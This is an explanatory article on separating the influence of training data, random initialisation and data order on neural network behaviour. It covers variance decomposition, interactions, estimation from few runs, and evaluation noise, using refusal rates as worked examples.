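# How much of a model's behaviour comes from its training data and how much from its random initialisation

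## What varies between training runs, and what a share of variance means

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights start as random numbers, and a training procedure changes them little by little until the network does well on a set of examples. The network with its final weights is a trained model. Running the procedure twice from different random numbers gives two models that behave somewhat differently. For example, one may refuse a request that the other grants, or misread a kind of photograph that the other reads correctly. Training on different examples also gives a different model. A percentage can be put on how much of a model's behaviour comes from its training data and how much from its random start, but only after somebody has decided which runs to compare. The percentage is then the answer to a narrower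 question than the one most people had in mind.

### A training run as a function

A training run is one complete execution of a training procedure, which yields one trained model. It helps to think of a run as a function in the mathematical sense, a rule that returns the same output whenever it receives the same inputs. van den Berg, Ramabhadran and Picheny (2016), in *Training variance and performance evaluation of neural networks in speech*, wrote training as *M*(*θ*, *s*), where *θ* is the set-up (the network's design, the training algorithm and its settings), *s* is the state of the random-number generator, and the value of the function is the trained model. Two inputs are too few for the present question, since *s* covers the starting weights and the order of the examples together, and the data have no place of their own. A longer list keeps them apart:

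model = *M*(architecture, data content, initialisation, data order, environment, arithmetic)

The architecture is the layout of the network, and the settings of the training algorithm can be grouped with it. The initialisation is the set of random starting values of the weights. These values have to differ, because if every weight in a layer started at the same value, every unit in that layer would receive the same correction at every step and the units would never learn to compute different things.

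Training then repeats a loop. The procedure takes a small group of examples, called a batch, computes the network's outputs for them, and uses a formula to measure how far those outputs are from the desired ones. It works out which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, moves every weight a little in that direction, and goes on to the next batch. Data content is which examples are in the training set, and data order is the sequence and grouping in which they arrive. Order matters because each step starts from the weights left by the previous step, so the same examples in a different order will generally produce different final weights.

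Large language models go through this loop in stages. Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage, using broad data such as text from the web. Fine-tuning is a later, smaller stage that uses chosen data, such as conversations that show how an assistant should answer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, receives rewards and learns from its own attempts rather than from a fixed set of examples. The tasks, rules and rewards make up the training environment, which replaces the data set as an input. Each stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so the random initialisation sets the weights before pretraining, and whatever effect it still has on them carries over into later stages.

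Some training procedures add other sources of randomness. Besides initialisation and data order, *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) lists the random division of data into training and test sets, random changes to the training examples (augmentation), and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

The last input is arithmetic. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Real machines keep more digits, but a graphics processor may split one long sum over thousands of parallel lanes, and the order in which it combines the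 partial sums can vary between machines and sometimes between two executions on the same machine. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large language model, identifies this order of accumulation as the typical source of non-determinism in training. The empirical study *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) summarises a scheme by Pham and colleagues that separates algorithmic sources of randomness, which designers put in on purpose, from implementation sources, which come with the hardware.

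At the end of the run, researchers test the model and record a score, such as the fraction of questions it answers correctly or the fraction of harmful requests it refuses. When people compare the behaviour of several runs, they nearly always compare such scores.

Fixing every input to training, including the random numbers, fixes the resulting model. Van den Berg and colleagues describe training with an uncontrolled random-number generator as a draw from a distribution of possible models, rather than the evaluation of a function. Developers normally know which data they used, but they cannot tell from one model alone whether another draw would have been much the same.

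### What a seed does

The random numbers used in training come from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure that turns one starting number, called the seed, into a long sequence with no visible pattern. According to *Reproducibility* (2018), part of the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, a fixed seed produces the same series of random numbers on every execution in the same environment, provided that the user has removed all other sources of non-determinism. The size of the seed has no useful meaning, and neighbouring seeds such as 7 and 8 give unrelated sequences.

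What a seed controls depends on how the training program is written. A program may use several random number generators, and PyTorch gives separate commands to seed its own, Python's and NumPy's. The documentation for Hugging Face's *Trainer*, a popular training tool, lists one setting called `seed` and another called `data_seed` for sampling the data. If the user leaves `data_seed` empty, the tool uses `seed` for both. A researcher who changes only "the seed" may therefore change both the initialisation and the data order, and many papers use the word to mean both. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which presents a collection of language models that differ in their seeds, defines the seed as what determines both the initialisation and the data order.

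Not every paper uses one seed for both initialisation and data order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) has a "train seed" for the initialisation and a "data seed" for the shuffled order. In the training code behind *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, the seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but not the shuffling, so runs with different seeds used the examples in the same order. Two papers can therefore both report results "over three seeds" but have varied different things. An effect of the seed can be attributed to initialisation only if the experimenters kept the data order fixed.

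The same seed can also produce different runs on different machines. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a language model built so that outsiders can replay any step of its training exactly. They call a computation deterministic if it gives the same result each time on the same machine with the same software, and reproducible if the result is the same to the last bit on different hardware. A seed alone does not ensure reproducibility, because ordinary processors, Nvidia graphics processors and Apple graphics processors each have their own random number generator and produce different sequences from the same seed. With conventional loading software, changing the number of machines that share the work also changes the data order and therefore the batches. For reproducibility, Donaghy and colleagues had to compute each random value directly from the seed and a position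 in the sequence, and define the stream of training text independently of the machines.

### Data content and data order

When a training set is finite and a run goes through all of it, shuffling the examples changes their order but not the content of the training data. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes a case where experimenters can still separate order from content, even though training also alters the images at random. If they fix the seed for the alterations and vary only the seed for the order, the network receives the same altered images in a different sequence.

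In language models, the distinction between the content of the training data and its order is slightly blurred. A training program usually joins documents end to end and cuts the result into pieces of equal length. If it shuffles the documents before cutting, a new seed changes which documents share a piece and where the cuts fall, so some pieces exist in no other run. For this reason, van der Wal and colleagues prefer the term "batch composition" to "data order" for their own models. If a run stops before it has used the whole collection, the shuffle also determines which documents the model is never trained on. And if the same seed controls the random split between training and test examples, changing it changes the content of the training data. The distinction is still useful, because two shuffles of one collection are far more alike than a collection of news articles and a collection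 of computer code. But "same data, different seed" can mean different things in different studies, so it helps to check what each study kept the same.

### Why models show a behaviour, and why runs differ in it

Suppose a laboratory trains a thousand language models on the same English text, each from a different seed, and asks them all a question in English. All of them answer in English. If each model is scored on whether it answers in English, the variance of the scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean, is zero. There is therefore no variance to attribute to either the data or the seed. The data are still responsible for the behaviour, because no model would have answered in English if the laboratory had used only Finnish text.

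A factor's share of variance measures how much of the difference between training runs it accounts for. It can help explain why some models refuse a request that others grant, but not why all of them answer in English. A factor that is the same in every run accounts for none of the variance, however much the behaviour depends on it. Architecture is usually such a factor, because most experiments hold it fixed. Heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences in a population, has the same limitation. The essay *Heritability* gives the example of the number of arms a person has, which genes obviously cause but which can have low heritability because nearly everyone has two.

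For a single model, it makes no sense to assign one percentage of a behaviour to data and another to initialisation. The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted as Lewontin, 2006). If two men each lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volume of mortar and the volume of brick. Data and initialisation are like the mortar and the bricks. Training works on both at every step, and without either there would be no trained model. We can still sensibly ask whether a single model's behaviour would be there after training on other data or from another seed.

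### A share belongs to a stated set of runs

A share of variance is the fraction of the differences among a stated set of runs that an analysis assigns to one factor, so it depends on which runs are in the set. Suppose a laboratory measures how often its models refuse harmless requests. It randomly splits one collection of conversations into two halves and trains ten models on each half, all from different seeds. The models trained on one half refuse 10 per cent of the requests on average and those trained on the other refuse 11 per cent, while individual models within each half range from about 5 to 16 per cent. Nearly all of the variance in this set lies between seeds, and the laboratory reports that the data hardly matter.

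Now the laboratory replaces one half of the data with conversations in which the assistant refuses at every opportunity. The ten models trained on these refuse 60 per cent of harmless requests on average, and still differ from one another by only a few percentage points. Nearly all of the variance now lies between the data sets, although the training procedure and the seed's effect in percentage points are unchanged. The seed's share fell only because the gap between the two data sets' average refusal rates grew. The laboratory could also reduce the data's share to zero by training all twenty models on one data set. Training nineteen models on one data set and one on the other would give yet another share.

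Lewontin made this point about genes and environments, where the result of the analysis depends on which genotypes and environments are in the population and in what numbers. A factor's share may be small because the factor has little effect under any conditions or because it barely varied in the sample, and the share alone doesn't show which. The choice of runs matters even more if a data set has a large effect with some seeds and a small one with others, which statisticians call an interaction.

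For neural networks, this difficulty mostly concerns the data sets. Seeds have a fairly natural population, because the random number generator defines the distribution of starting weights and any handful of seeds is a fair sample from it. Nothing similar defines a population of data sets, so the experimenter has to choose them, and may choose two shuffled versions of an encyclopedia or an encyclopedia and a joke book. A percentage is close to meaningless without a description of the data sets. It also helps to know the spread across seeds in the units of the score, because adding a more extreme data set shrinks the seeds' share of the variance but does not by itself shrink that spread.

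### Who needs the answer

A researcher who finds a behaviour in one model, such as a tendency to flatter the user, will want to know whether it would recur if someone trained the model again. Van der Wal and colleagues warn that conclusions from single runs may mislead. If the next run will use the same data, the researcher needs to know how much the behaviour varies across seeds with the data held fixed. The data's share of the variance in a comparison that also varied the data is irrelevant here.

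A share of variance can mislead a developer who wants to get rid of the flattery by changing the data. New data may still help even if differences between seeds account for almost all the variation. A low share for the data means that the data sets in the experiment did not differ in the ways that affect flattery, but a data set that nobody has tried might. Lewontin called the parallel inference in genetics a fallacy, namely that a change of environment cannot alter a trait if genetic differences account for all its current variation. If that were true, inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable. To find out whether the proposed data helps, the developer has to train on it from several seeds and compare the results.

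The third case is someone who can afford to train several copies and plans to keep the best, which makes variation between seeds useful. Van den Berg and colleagues note that a method with little variance may be preferable when evaluating the method itself, whereas a larger variance makes it easier to find a good model when all one wants is a model to use. The plan fails if the copies hardly differ. It also fails if they differ only by luck on a short test, because the best copy's advantage will then disappear on the next test. Few organisations can afford to pretrain a large language model ten times, but many could afford to fine-tune one ten times. In that case, the variation that matters is what the fine-tuning seeds can still produce from a single set of pretrained weights.

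## How to calculate the shares and the interaction

A laboratory has two collections of training text, corpus 1 and corpus 2, and two sets of random starting weights, A and B. It trains one model from each combination, keeps all other inputs the same, and records how often each of the four models refuses harmless requests. Statisticians call this a crossed design, and each combination a cell.

| | Initialisation A | Initialisation B | Average |
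|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus 1 | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Corpus 2 | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| Average | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Corpus 2 produces more refusals on average. The effect of initialisation depends on the corpus, since starting from B instead of A raises the refusal rate by 20 percentage points with corpus 1 and lowers it by 20 with corpus 2. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. For now, we assume that these four runs are the only ones of interest and that their rates are exact.

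### The law of total variance

Y is a run's refusal rate, D is its training corpus and I is its initialisation. E[Y] is the average of Y over all the runs, which is 30 in this example. The conditional expectation E[Y | D] is the average over the runs that share corpus D, which is 20 for corpus 1 and 40 for corpus 2. The conditional variance Var(Y | D) is the variance of Y among those same runs.

The distance of any run from the overall average breaks into two steps, one from the run to its corpus average and one from the corpus average to the overall average:

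Y − E[Y] = (Y − E[Y | D]) + (E[Y | D] − E[Y])

Now square both sides and average over the runs. The right-hand side gives the two squares plus twice the product of the two brackets. That product averages to zero, because within one corpus the right-hand bracket is a constant while the left-hand bracket averages to zero by the definition of an average. What remains is the law of total variance:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | D)] + Var(E[Y | D])

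The total variance is the average variance within a corpus plus the variance between the corpus averages. In the table, the two rates for each corpus lie 10 points either side of their average, so the variance within each corpus is 100 squared points. The corpus averages, 20 and 40, lie 10 points either side of 30, which adds another 100, for a total of 200. Calculating the total directly gives the same result, since the four rates lie 20, 0, 20 and 0 points from 30, and the average of the squares of these distances is 200.

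If we apply the law with D, data account for half of the variance and initialisation for the other half, but applying it with I is equally valid and gives a different split. The averages for the two initialisations are both 30, so the variance between them is zero, and the whole 200 lies within initialisations. By the same reasoning, data now account for all of the variance and initialisation for none.

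### Main effects, interaction and total effects

The analysis of variance removes this dependence on where one starts. It writes each run's rate as a sum of four terms:

Y = E[Y] + g(D) + h(I) + k(D, I)

Here g(D) = E[Y | D] − E[Y] is the amount by which a corpus shifts the average, and h(I) = E[Y | I] − E[Y] is the same for an initialisation. The last term, k(D, I), is what remains in each cell after subtracting the other terms. In the table, g is −10 for corpus 1 and +10 for corpus 2, and h is zero for both initialisations. Without an interaction, the model trained on corpus 1 from A would have a rate of 20 per cent. Its rate is 10 per cent, so k is −10. The same calculation gives +10 for corpus 1 with B, +10 for corpus 2 with A, and −10 for corpus 2 with B.

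If data and initialisation vary independently, as they do when every corpus meets every initialisation equally often, all the products of different terms average to zero and the variances simply add:

V = V_D + V_I + V_DI

The main effect of data is V_D = Var(E[Y | D]), and the main effect of initialisation is V_I = Var(E[Y | I]). The interaction, V_DI = V − V_D − V_I, is the variance that arises because the effect of each factor depends on the other. In squared points, V_D = 100, V_I = 0 and V_DI = 100. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, proved that this is the only split that treats the factors alike and makes the variance explained by any group of factors equal the sum of the main effects and interactions within that group.

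The total effect of a factor is its main effect plus every interaction it takes part in. For data this is V_D + V_DI, which the law of total variance turns into something an experimenter can measure directly. Since V = E[Var(Y | I)] + V_I,

total effect of data = V − V_I = E[Var(Y | I)]

and likewise the total effect of initialisation is E[Var(Y | D)]. To measure a factor's total effect, one therefore fixes everything else, varies that factor, and averages the resulting variance over the settings of everything else.

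### Why 100, 50 and 0 per cent are all correct

Suppose three people analyse the same four runs. The first fixes the initialisation and varies the corpus. With initialisation A, the rates are 10 and 50, so the variance is 400. With initialisation B, both rates are 30, so the variance is zero. The average of the two variances is 200, which equals the total variance, so the first analyst attributes 100 per cent of the variance to data. The second fixes the corpus and varies the initialisation, finds a variance of 100 with either corpus, and attributes 50 per cent to initialisation. The third averages each initialisation's rates over the two corpora, gets 30 for both, and reports that initialisation has a main effect of 0 per cent.

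All three figures are correct. The 100 per cent is the total effect of data, the 50 per cent is the total effect of initialisation, and the 0 per cent is the main effect of initialisation. The two total effects add up to 150 per cent because both include the interaction. The two main effects exclude it and add up to only 50 per cent. Giving half of the interaction to each factor would make the shares sum to 100 per cent, with 75 for data and 25 for initialisation, but the equal split is a convention that no measurement supports over any other division.

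The right figure depends on what it will be used for. For retraining on the same corpus, it is the total effect of initialisation, which is 100 squared points, or a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. For a developer who knows the starting weights but not the corpus, it is the main effect of initialisation, which is zero because knowing the weights doesn't improve a guess at the refusal rate. The average of 200 squared points for data is a poor guide once the initialisation is fixed. A laboratory that compared the corpora using only initialisation A would find a gap of 40 points, while one that used only B would conclude that the choice of corpus is irrelevant.

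An interaction also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose that a change of initialisation raises the refusal rate from 1 to 2 per cent with one corpus and from 10 to 20 per cent with another. In percentage points, the effect is ten times as large with the second corpus, so the interaction is substantial. On a logarithmic scale, the two effects are equal because both rates double, so there is no interaction. The interaction in the refusal table cannot be removed by any rescaling that preserves the order of the rates, because the change of initialisation raises the rate with one corpus and lowers it with the other.

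### How the order of the split changed the verdict in research

Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, used the law of total variance to study how the variance of predictions changes with width in image classifiers with a single hidden layer. For each width they trained 100 networks, combining 10 random seeds for the sampling of the training data with 10 for the randomness of training, such as the initial weights. They split the variance of a network's outputs, averaged over the test images, into two terms. "Variance due to sampling" was the variance between training sets after averaging over training randomness. "Variance due to optimization" was the variance among networks trained on the same training set, averaged over training sets. In wide networks, the optimisation term fell as width increased, while the sampling term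 rose slowly and levelled off, so sampling accounted for most of the variance.

In the notation above, Neal and colleagues' sampling term is V_D and their optimisation term is V_I + V_DI. The split therefore compares the main effect of the data with the total effect of training randomness, which includes the interaction. They presented it as one of several ways to separate the two. The choice makes little difference to their conclusion about wide networks, where V_I + V_DI is small. Neither variance can be negative, so both must be small, and counting the interaction with the data instead would change very little. When the optimisation term is large, the labels can mislead, because much of that term may be interaction.

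The interpolation threshold is the point at which a model has just enough adjustable weights to fit every training example exactly. Test error often rises sharply there and falls again as the model grows further, a pattern called double descent. Adlam and Pennington worked out the variance around the threshold for a simplified network. When they split it as Neal and colleagues had, the variance due to optimisation grew without limit. When they instead fixed the initial weights and averaged the variance over data sets, the variance due to sampling grew without limit. The symmetric analysis showed that both main effects stay finite at the threshold, while the interaction grows without limit.

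This reading has a consequence that one can test. If a developer averages the predictions of models trained from *p* initialisations on each of *q* data sets, the variance falls to

V_I/*p* + V_D/*q* + V_DI/(*p* × *q*)

Averaging over either the training data or the initialisation shrinks the interaction. In simulations by Adlam and Pennington, either kind of averaging was enough to reduce the spike in test error. If initialisation alone caused the spike, averaging over data sets from the same starting weights would have left it in place.

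Lin and Dobriban (2020), in *What Causes the Test Error?*, reached the same conclusion in a similar setting, called a random-features model. The network receives *d* input numbers, and a hidden layer with random weights turns them into *p* new numbers, called features. Training leaves these weights as initialised and adjusts only the output layer, which combines the features into a prediction. It chooses the output weights that minimise the squared error on *n* examples plus a penalty on large weights. The target is a linear function of the inputs, and the training labels contain some noise. The variance therefore has three sources: which examples are in the training set, the label noise, and the random hidden layer.

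Lin and Dobriban solved this model exactly for very large networks, which gave them a formula for each part of the variance. One case they plot has 0.8 features per input and label noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 against a signal of 1. It has as many features as training examples, which puts the model at the interpolation threshold. Their formulas give the following shares of the variance for the small penalty used in the plot, 0.01, and for the penalty that minimises the test error in this case, 0.36.

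| Part of the variance | Penalty 0.01 | Best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, main effect | 10% | 41% |
| Initialisation, main effect | 9% | 20% |
| Examples and initialisation | 54% | 23% |
| Examples and label noise | 12% | 12% |
| All three together | 16% | 4% |
| Total variance | 1.47 | 0.25 |

With the small penalty, the interaction between examples and initialisation is more than five times as large as either main effect. A step-by-step split assigns this interaction to whichever of the two is removed first. Removing the variance related to label noise, then everything related to the examples, and finally initialisation gives the examples 64 per cent and initialisation 9 per cent. Swapping the last two steps gives initialisation 63 per cent and the examples 10 per cent. An earlier analysis by d'Ascoli and colleagues used the second order and concluded that label noise and initialisation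 dominate the variance.

The best penalty cuts the total variance to a sixth of its former size and the interaction between examples and initialisation to about a fourteenth, while the main effects shrink much less. Lin and Dobriban say they do not fully understand why the interaction is so large when the penalty is small. Part of the reason may be that a model at the threshold has only just enough parameters to fit its training examples. Whether it needs very large output weights to fit them then depends on the particular combination of random features and training examples.

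These results show that an interaction can outweigh both main effects in an ordinary model, and that changing one training setting can reduce it. They do not measure how large the interaction is in a language model. In practice, training adjusts every layer, whereas the random hidden layer here permanently limits the model. "Data" here also means a fresh sample of examples from one unchanging source, so the main effect of data measures chance differences between samples. Two deliberately different corpora could differ far more.

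### Estimating the parts from a sample of runs

So far the runs in the table were the whole set of interest. Usually they are a sample, and the experimenter wants to know about initialisations, and perhaps corpora, that nobody has tried. Suppose that the experiment crosses *a* corpora with *b* initialisations and has *r* replicates, or repeated runs, in every cell. Four quantities come straight from the scores:

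- S_D is the sample variance of the corpus averages: add up their squared distances from the overall average and divide by *a* − 1.
- S_I is the sample variance of the initialisation averages, with *b* − 1 as the divisor.
- Q measures the leftovers. For each cell, take the cell average, subtract the corpus average and the initialisation average, and add back the overall average. Square the results, add them up, and divide by (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1).
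- W is the sample variance among the replicates in a cell, averaged over all cells.

Writing V_E for the residual variance between replicates, the estimates are:

V_E = W

V_DI = Q − W/*r*

V_D = S_D − Q/*b*

V_I = S_I − Q/*a*

The subtractions correct for chance differences between averages of a few runs. Two corpora with identical effects would still have different averages over five initialisations, because a fifth of the interaction variance and a share of the residual variance remain after averaging. Omitting the subtractions attributes that remainder to the data. The formulas also treat the corpora and the initialisations as samples from larger populations. If only two particular corpora are of interest, reporting the difference between their averages, with its uncertainty, is simpler than estimating a variance.

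A useful replicate keeps the corpus and the starting weights and changes some other input, most often the data order. V_E then contains the main effect of data order and all its interactions, including any with initialisation. A run repeated with every input unchanged is not a useful replicate, because it returns the same model, which makes W zero and confirms only that the software works. Testing one model twice does not count as a replicate either, since the two scores can differ only through measurement noise.

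With one run per cell, W cannot be calculated, and Q estimates only the sum V_DI + V_E. In the refusal table, Q is 400. That could all be interaction, but the same pattern could easily arise without any if a new data order typically moved a model's rate by 20 points, a variance of 400. The main effects can still be estimated, because their formulas need Q but not W, so an experimenter who wants only the main effects does better to add corpora and initialisations than replicates. Fixing one data order for all the runs also removes the ambiguity, apart from measurement noise, but the interaction might differ under another data order.

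Many experiments use fresh seeds for each corpus, so that no initialisation appears with more than one corpus. This nested design can separate V_D from the variance within a corpus, but it cannot separate V_I from V_DI. The fraction of variance between corpora is called the intraclass correlation. Reusing seed numbers does not always make the design crossed. If each corpus has its own vocabulary, the networks' input layers differ in size, and the same seed may fill the remaining layers with different numbers. To cross the factors, the experimenter has to make sure that the starting weights are the same for every corpus.

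### How uncertain a variance from a few runs is

The variance of five runs is much less certain than their average, though people often take it at face value. If the scores follow a normal distribution with true variance *σ*², and *s*² is the sample variance of *n* runs, then (*n* − 1)*s*²/*σ*² follows a chi-squared distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. For five runs, this quantity falls between 0.484 and 11.14 in 95 per cent of experiments. Solving for *σ*² gives a 95 per cent interval from 4/11.14 to 4/0.484 times *s*², or about 0.36 to 8.3 times.

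| Runs | Interval for the variance, as a multiple of the estimate | Interval for the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 to 1,018 | 0.45 to 32 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 | 0.60 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 | 0.69 to 1.8 |
| 30 | 0.63 to 1.8 | 0.80 to 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.77 to 1.3 | 0.88 to 1.2 |

If five seeds give refusal rates with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 1.8 to 8.6 points. If a laboratory compares two training procedures using five models each, one sample variance must be about 9.6 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Showing that a change to training makes models more consistent therefore takes many more than five runs per procedure, unless the effect is very large.

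In a crossed design, the precision of the V_D estimate depends mainly on the number of corpora. Training fifty models on each of two corpora takes 100 runs and gives a very precise estimate of the difference between those two corpora. But the variance among corpora in general is still estimated from a sample of two, so the first row of the table applies. Using more corpora, with fewer seeds on each, would give a better estimate of V_D.

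The intervals assume a normal distribution, which is doubtful for many behaviours. If most seeds give a model that almost never refuses and one seed in twenty gives a model that refuses constantly, five runs will usually miss the rare kind. The sample variance is then tiny, and the true variance can lie far above the upper end of the interval.

### Negative estimates and shares that add up to more than 100 per cent

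An estimate of a variance can be negative, even though the variance itself cannot. This happens with the refusal table if the two corpora and the two initialisations are treated as samples from larger populations. The corpus averages are 20 and 40, so S_D = 200. The initialisation averages are equal, so S_I = 0, and Q = 400. The formulas then give V_D = 200 − 400/2 = 0, V_I = 0 − 400/2 = −200, and 400 for the interaction and residual together. The earlier calculation on the same table gave 100, 0 and 100.

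The negative estimate is arithmetically correct. The earlier figures describe these four runs, while the new ones estimate what would happen with other corpora and initialisations. The two initialisation averages differ by less than we would expect from chance alone, given such large leftovers, so the formula gives −200. An estimator that is right on average must sometimes fall below zero when the true value is small. A strongly negative estimate usually means that the sample is too small to support any share, as it is here. Replacing negative estimates with zero for dozens of behaviours and then averaging the results will overstate the factor's effect.

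In a balanced crossed design, the main effects calculated directly from the runs can never add up to more than 100 per cent. If the reported shares do, either somebody has added up total effects or the factors did not vary independently. Suppose that the laboratory in the refusal table had done only two of its four runs, corpus 1 from initialisation A and corpus 2 from initialisation B, with rates of 10 and 30 per cent. The corpus would account for all of the difference, and so would the initialisation, which makes 200 per cent. The two factors are confounded because they changed together, and no calculation can separate them afterwards.

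A milder case comes from *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language*, in which Arabov and Khaybullina (2026) adapted existing models to Bashkir, a Turkic language with little text online. They measured, among other things, what fraction of the generated text was in Bashkir. For each factor separately, they divided the variation between its groups by the total variation, which gives a one-way share, written η². Over nine runs, the shares were 81 per cent for architecture, 27 per cent for the method of adaptation and 8 per cent for the seed, which add up to 116 per cent. For perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, the shares over 15 runs were 54, 73 and 13 per cent, or 140 per cent in all.

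Arabov and Khaybullina explain that the shares overlap because they trained the three small architectures only by updating every weight, and the three large ones only by QLoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The architecture therefore determines the method, so the 81 per cent for architecture already includes the 27 per cent for method. They advise reading the method's share as a contrast between small, fully trained models and large ones adapted by QLoRA, and they call for a crossed design to separate the effects of method and architecture.

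The seed's share has a similar defect. The small models had two seeds and the large ones only one, so every run with the second seed used a small model. Part of the seed's 8 per cent may therefore be due to the difference between small and large models.

One-way shares of this kind also lack the corrections described above. They are never negative, and they are too high when there are many groups and few runs. On average, *k* labels assigned at random to *n* runs explain (*k* − 1)/(*n* − 1) of the variation. For six architectures and 15 runs, that is 5/14, or 36 per cent. Arabov and Khaybullina report the same share, 36 per cent, for architecture on another measure, bits per byte, which corrects perplexity for differences in how models split text into pieces. This share is far from significant in their own test.

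## How to choose the behaviour and remove measurement noise

So far we have assumed that the refusal rates are exact. A real rate comes from a limited number of prompts, often with one randomly sampled answer to each, so even two identical models can get different scores. If the experimenter does not remove this noise, it looks like a difference between runs and is usually counted in the seed's share. But the experimenter has to choose a score first, and that choice can change the result more than any correction for noise.

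### Accuracy, agreement and divergence

Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. They may have answered the same 60 correctly, or they may have as few as 20 correct answers in common, but their average accuracy is the same either way. Average accuracy is good enough for someone who wants to know how capable the next model will be, but not for someone who worries about the answer to one particular question.

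Van der Wal and colleagues measured both accuracy and agreement in the PolyPythias, which comprise ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, or weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests hardly depended on the seed, apart from two runs. For agreement they used Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed rate of identical answers, *p*, with the rate *c* that chance alone would produce:

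κ = (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa between runs of the same model size peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25 per cent, as with four equally popular options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 62.5 per cent of the questions. More than a third of the answers would then differ between seeds, although accuracy barely changes. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models began by choosing the same wrong answers, so the early peak probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge. These seeds also change the data order, which may cause some of the disagreement.

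The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size. Only these runs had sudden spikes in training error, and only they had an accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size on any of four tests. A few such runs can account for most of the variance. If eight runs score 60 per cent and two score 50, the standard deviation is about 4 points, but without those two it is zero. Leaving such runs out makes sense when studying normal training, but not when predicting how the next run will turn out.

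Agreement counts only the answer that a model chooses. If one model refuses a request with a probability of 10 per cent and another with 40 per cent, the most likely response of both is to comply, and a test of agreement may treat them as identical. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares the whole distributions. It multiplies the probability of each output under the first model by the logarithm of the ratio of the two models' probabilities, and adds up the results. Here that gives

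0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same.

In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) calculated this divergence for five of the PolyPythias seeds at each size. They compared the models' predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word) at 4,662 places in a text. For the first 16 training steps, the divergence hardly changed, because every model still gave all tokens nearly equal probability. It fell sharply until about step 256, while the models learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 it rose sharply, as the models began to use the context, each in a different way. After that it fell slowly, though faster in larger models. The smallest models finished about as far apart as they had started. All the models kept getting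 better at predicting the text, even while their predictions were growing less alike.

The divergence also depended on the kind of token. During training, models from different seeds became more similar in their predictions of common tokens and grammatical words such as "the", but their predictions of rare tokens ended up differing more than at initialisation. A researcher who scores predictions of unusual words will therefore find a larger seed effect than one who scores prepositions, even with the same models.

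### Subtracting the noise of a finite test

Suppose that every run receives its own 100 prompts, drawn independently, and answers each of them once. The average refusal rate is 20 per cent, and the rates of the different runs have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If all the runs had the same underlying rate *p*, each prompt would work like the toss of a biased coin, and the variance of a rate measured on *n* prompts would be

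*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* = 0.2 × 0.8/100 = 0.0016

The square root of the sampling variance is 0.04, so sampling alone produces a standard deviation of about 4 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting this standard error beside every score. Sampling noise can be removed by subtracting variances rather than standard deviations. Subtracting the sampling variance of 16 squared points from the observed variance of 25 leaves 9, so real differences between runs have a standard deviation of about 3 points.

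The correction can change the shares of variance attributed to data and seeds. If the variance between corpora is also 25 squared points, and test noise has inflated only the variance between seeds, then data and seeds each appear to account for half of the variance before the correction. Afterwards, seeds account for 9 of the remaining 34 squared points, or 26 per cent, and data for 74 per cent.

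With few runs, the corrected figure is very uncertain. For ten runs with an observed variance of 25, the 95 per cent interval for the variance is about 12 to 83. Once the sampling variance of 16 is subtracted, the real standard deviation could be anything from zero to about 8 points. Using more prompts per run reduces the sampling noise. With 1,600 prompts per run, the noise would have a standard deviation of only 1 point, and subtracting it would change the result little.

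The coin-toss formula holds only if the prompts are independent. Ten requests, each paraphrased ten ways, give much less information than a hundred unrelated prompts. Miller gives the real example of DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits noise into prediction noise, which comes from sampling an answer to a given question, and data noise, which comes from using a finite sample of questions. More answers to the same questions reduce only the prediction noise. In an example by Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Sampling the answers then contributes 1/6 to the variance per question, and the choice of questions contributes 1/12. Two answers per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half,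 but the reduction can never exceed two-thirds. Where the answer is a single token, using its probability instead of sampling removes prediction noise altogether.

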